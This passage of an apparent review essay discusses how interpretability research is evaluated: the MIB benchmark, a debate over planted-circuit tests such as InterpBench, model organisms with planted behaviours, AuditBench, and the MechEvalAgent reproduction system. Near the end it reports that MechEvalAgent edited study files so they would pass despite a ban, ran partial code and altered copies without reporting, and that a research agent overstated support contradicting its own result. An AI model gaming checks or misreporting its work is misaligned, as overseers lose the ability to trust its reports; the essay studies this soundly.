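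Researchers still score explanations outside MIB. *FIND*, which tests descriptions of hidden functions, came out two years before MIB, and Khan and colleagues and Haklay and colleagues each published tests of written explanations in 2026. But these tests usually need a language model as a judge, while scoring a list of edges takes fewer resources and is less controversial. Localization therefore better suits researchers who mainly want a number that reviewers will accept.

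### How much narrowing a small contest can do

The contest's low turnout is evidence against both the hope that benchmarks would attract newcomers and the fear that they would take over the field. With so few entrants, it can't have diverted many people from other questions.

MIB could still have an indirect influence. Reviewers may start to expect a MIB score from anyone who proposes a way to find circuits, and researchers may drop ideas that can't produce one. Neither effect would show up in the number of entries. Researchers could look for both by randomly sampling interpretability papers from before and after 2025 and comparing how many study a benchmark task, how many only locate components and how many propose a mechanism that nobody had suggested before. Without such a comparison, one can say only that the benchmarks favour localization and named variables, and that researchers already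 favoured a few convenient tasks before the benchmarks existed.

### Can planted circuits do the job of a leaderboard?

In an online discussion in 2025, a critic of leaderboard-style research debated this with one of InterpBench's developers. The critic's opening post argued that people who build more capable models can get away with careless statistics, because public benchmarks soon show which ideas don't work. The critic added that interpretability researchers often have the same habits but no comparable test to reveal their mistakes.

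The critic gives saliency maps, studies of individual neurons and sparse autoencoders as examples. All three attracted great enthusiasm, but researchers later found that much of the apparent insight was noise or held only in selected cases. The critic thinks this can be worse than no progress, because other researchers then spend time debunking the results. According to a note to the post, which softens the criticism, autoencoders may still be promising.

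The post also describes a well-known study of the 6502, a simple computer chip whose design engineers understand completely. Researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to it, such as disabling parts of the chip and recording what each part responds to. The results looked plausible but did not show how the chip works. The critic concludes that interpretability researchers have to design their own safeguards, and that before publishing they should ask where they could be fooling themselves and what test would reveal it.

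InterpBench's developer draws a different lesson from the same study, which also recommends checking methods on systems like the chip, because people know how those systems work. The developer asks why the field shouldn't require methods to succeed on networks with a known mechanism. Researchers would then only have to build a realistic enough network, instead of anticipating every possible source of error. InterpBench was an attempt at this, and the developer still finds it plausible that a better version would lead to progress.

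The critic agrees that this is a good direction but sees a dilemma. If researchers train a network in a realistic way, they can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected. If they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training or the algorithm may be unrealistic. So people can't simply raise their score on InterpBench and trust that they are getting better at interpretability, the way they might with a test of a model's general knowledge.

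The two agree more than their opening positions suggest. Both say that the field has trouble getting rid of bad ideas and needs more tests with known answers. They disagree about how much a good score on such a test should count.

The evidence so far mostly supports the critic's caution. Gupta and colleagues avoided the first half of the dilemma by forcing their networks to follow a planned circuit, but this made the gradients small, which may have affected the ranking of methods. Other kinds of test model have a similar problem. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues studied language models that researchers had trained to behave in undesirable or unnatural ways. Earlier work had found that interpretability methods easily detect such behaviours, but researchers usually add them by further training a finished model, which may make detection unrealistically easy.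 Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues built a suite of models to investigate this and concluded that a model's interpretability depends strongly on how it was trained.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on a single collection of test models. It also suggests improving the developer's proposal by planting the same mechanism or behaviour with several training methods. A technique that works on all the versions is less likely to depend on a side effect of one of them. AuditBench already does this to some extent by planting each behaviour in two ways.

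Another participant in the discussion rejects benchmarks altogether. This person argues that AI safety researchers really want to know whether a network is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims, and that there is no partial progress to measure because they either know this or they don't. On this view, researchers therefore replace the question with an easier one, such as how the network will behave, which they can already find out by running it.

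Running a network only shows what it does on the inputs someone thinks of trying. In AuditBench, an agent that could only chat with a model usually missed the planted behaviour. The benchmark can also measure partial progress, since one tool can reveal more of the hidden behaviours than another. The objection is stronger if real scheming turns out to look quite different from planted behaviours, but then the problem is again how realistic the test models are.

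### Running the research again

One alternative to a leaderboard is to check each study by running its code. This requires no common task, so researchers can keep choosing their own questions. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tried to automate such checks for mechanistic interpretability in *The Story is Not the Science*. They argue that reviewers usually judge a paper by its text because they have no time to run the experiments.

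Their system, MechEvalAgent, is built on the coding agent Claude Code. It receives a study's plan, code, data and report, and answers a list of yes-or-no questions about three things:

- *Coherence*: whether the results support the conclusions and the code does what the plan describes.
- *Reproducibility*: whether the code runs and a fresh attempt gives the same results. The agent that repeats the experiments can't see the report, so it can't copy the numbers.
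- *Generalizability*: whether the findings also hold for another model, new data or a related task.

They tested the system on 30 pieces of research. AI agents produced 20 of them, half by repeating published studies and half by working on open questions such as how a model recognizes sarcasm. The other 10 were code repositories by human researchers. Three of the paper's authors answered the same questions by hand, with one person assigned to each piece.

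Some of the faults would have been hard to find by reading a report. In a study of how a model predicts acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the model's. MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment and got 0.72. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't said so. In another study, removing the proposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components, which contradicts the claim that the circuit was important. One of the human repositories lacked the code for two experiments described in the paper.

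An agent repeating the published study of the indirect object task wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the full model's. The negative sign means that the circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the famous conclusion from its training data. The circuit would have scored poorly on a leaderboard, but the score wouldn't have revealed that the written conclusion contradicted the result.

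MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 faults that the human reviewers found, and reported 51 more. Its answers agreed with theirs more than 80% of the time. The humans took 2.2 hours per study on average, while the agent usually took less than half an hour for research by AI agents and about an hour for repositories written by humans. When it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average.

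The comparison somewhat favours the agent. It went through each study three times and recorded a fault if any run found one, whereas each human reviewer had a single attempt. This gave the agent more chances to find real faults but also to raise false alarms. The reviewers gave its judgements average ratings above 4.7 out of 5, but they had co-written the paper and rated only one of the three runs. Agreement without running code was only 45% on yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The restricted versions tended to answer that a study had failed, so they were probably too strict rather than unable to spot faults.

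More than 90% of the studies had at least one reproducibility fault. However, two thirds of the sample came from AI agents, and many of the faults were programming errors that the agents fixed a few steps later. The system also counted repeated blocks of code as a fault, which the human reviewers often didn't. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 90% of interpretability research is wrong.

In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes changed a study's files so that the study would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and tracked every change, which mostly solved the problem. MechEvalAgent still sometimes ran only part of the code it was supposed to repeat, or altered its copy without reporting the change. Human reviewers also found 20 faults that it had missed. In one case, an agent had reported a neuron's effect on a single translation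 task as if it were the average over all tasks.

Human researchers are trying a similar approach in the Reproducibility Challenge that BlackboxNLP announced for 2026. Entrants take a published paper and test how well its findings hold up. They can try stronger baselines, remove parts of a method to see which ones matter, move to other models or languages, or score the results differently. The organizers welcome negative results, which often have no obvious place to appear. The workshop also announced a special track on reproducibility and reliability, with a separate deadline for the challenge at the end of July.

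The new challenge suits a field whose members disagree about what to measure, because nobody has to name the right variable or agree on a score first. An entrant can work with one paper and one small model. The challenge doesn't prove that the organizers considered the leaderboard a failure, since one workshop can support both.

Repeated experiments can't rank methods the way MIB does, because each study has its own task and measure. They also can't show on their own that an explanation is true. For example, anyone who reran Sutter and colleagues' code would presumably get the same perfect match with an untrained network. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to know to test the featurizer on new names.
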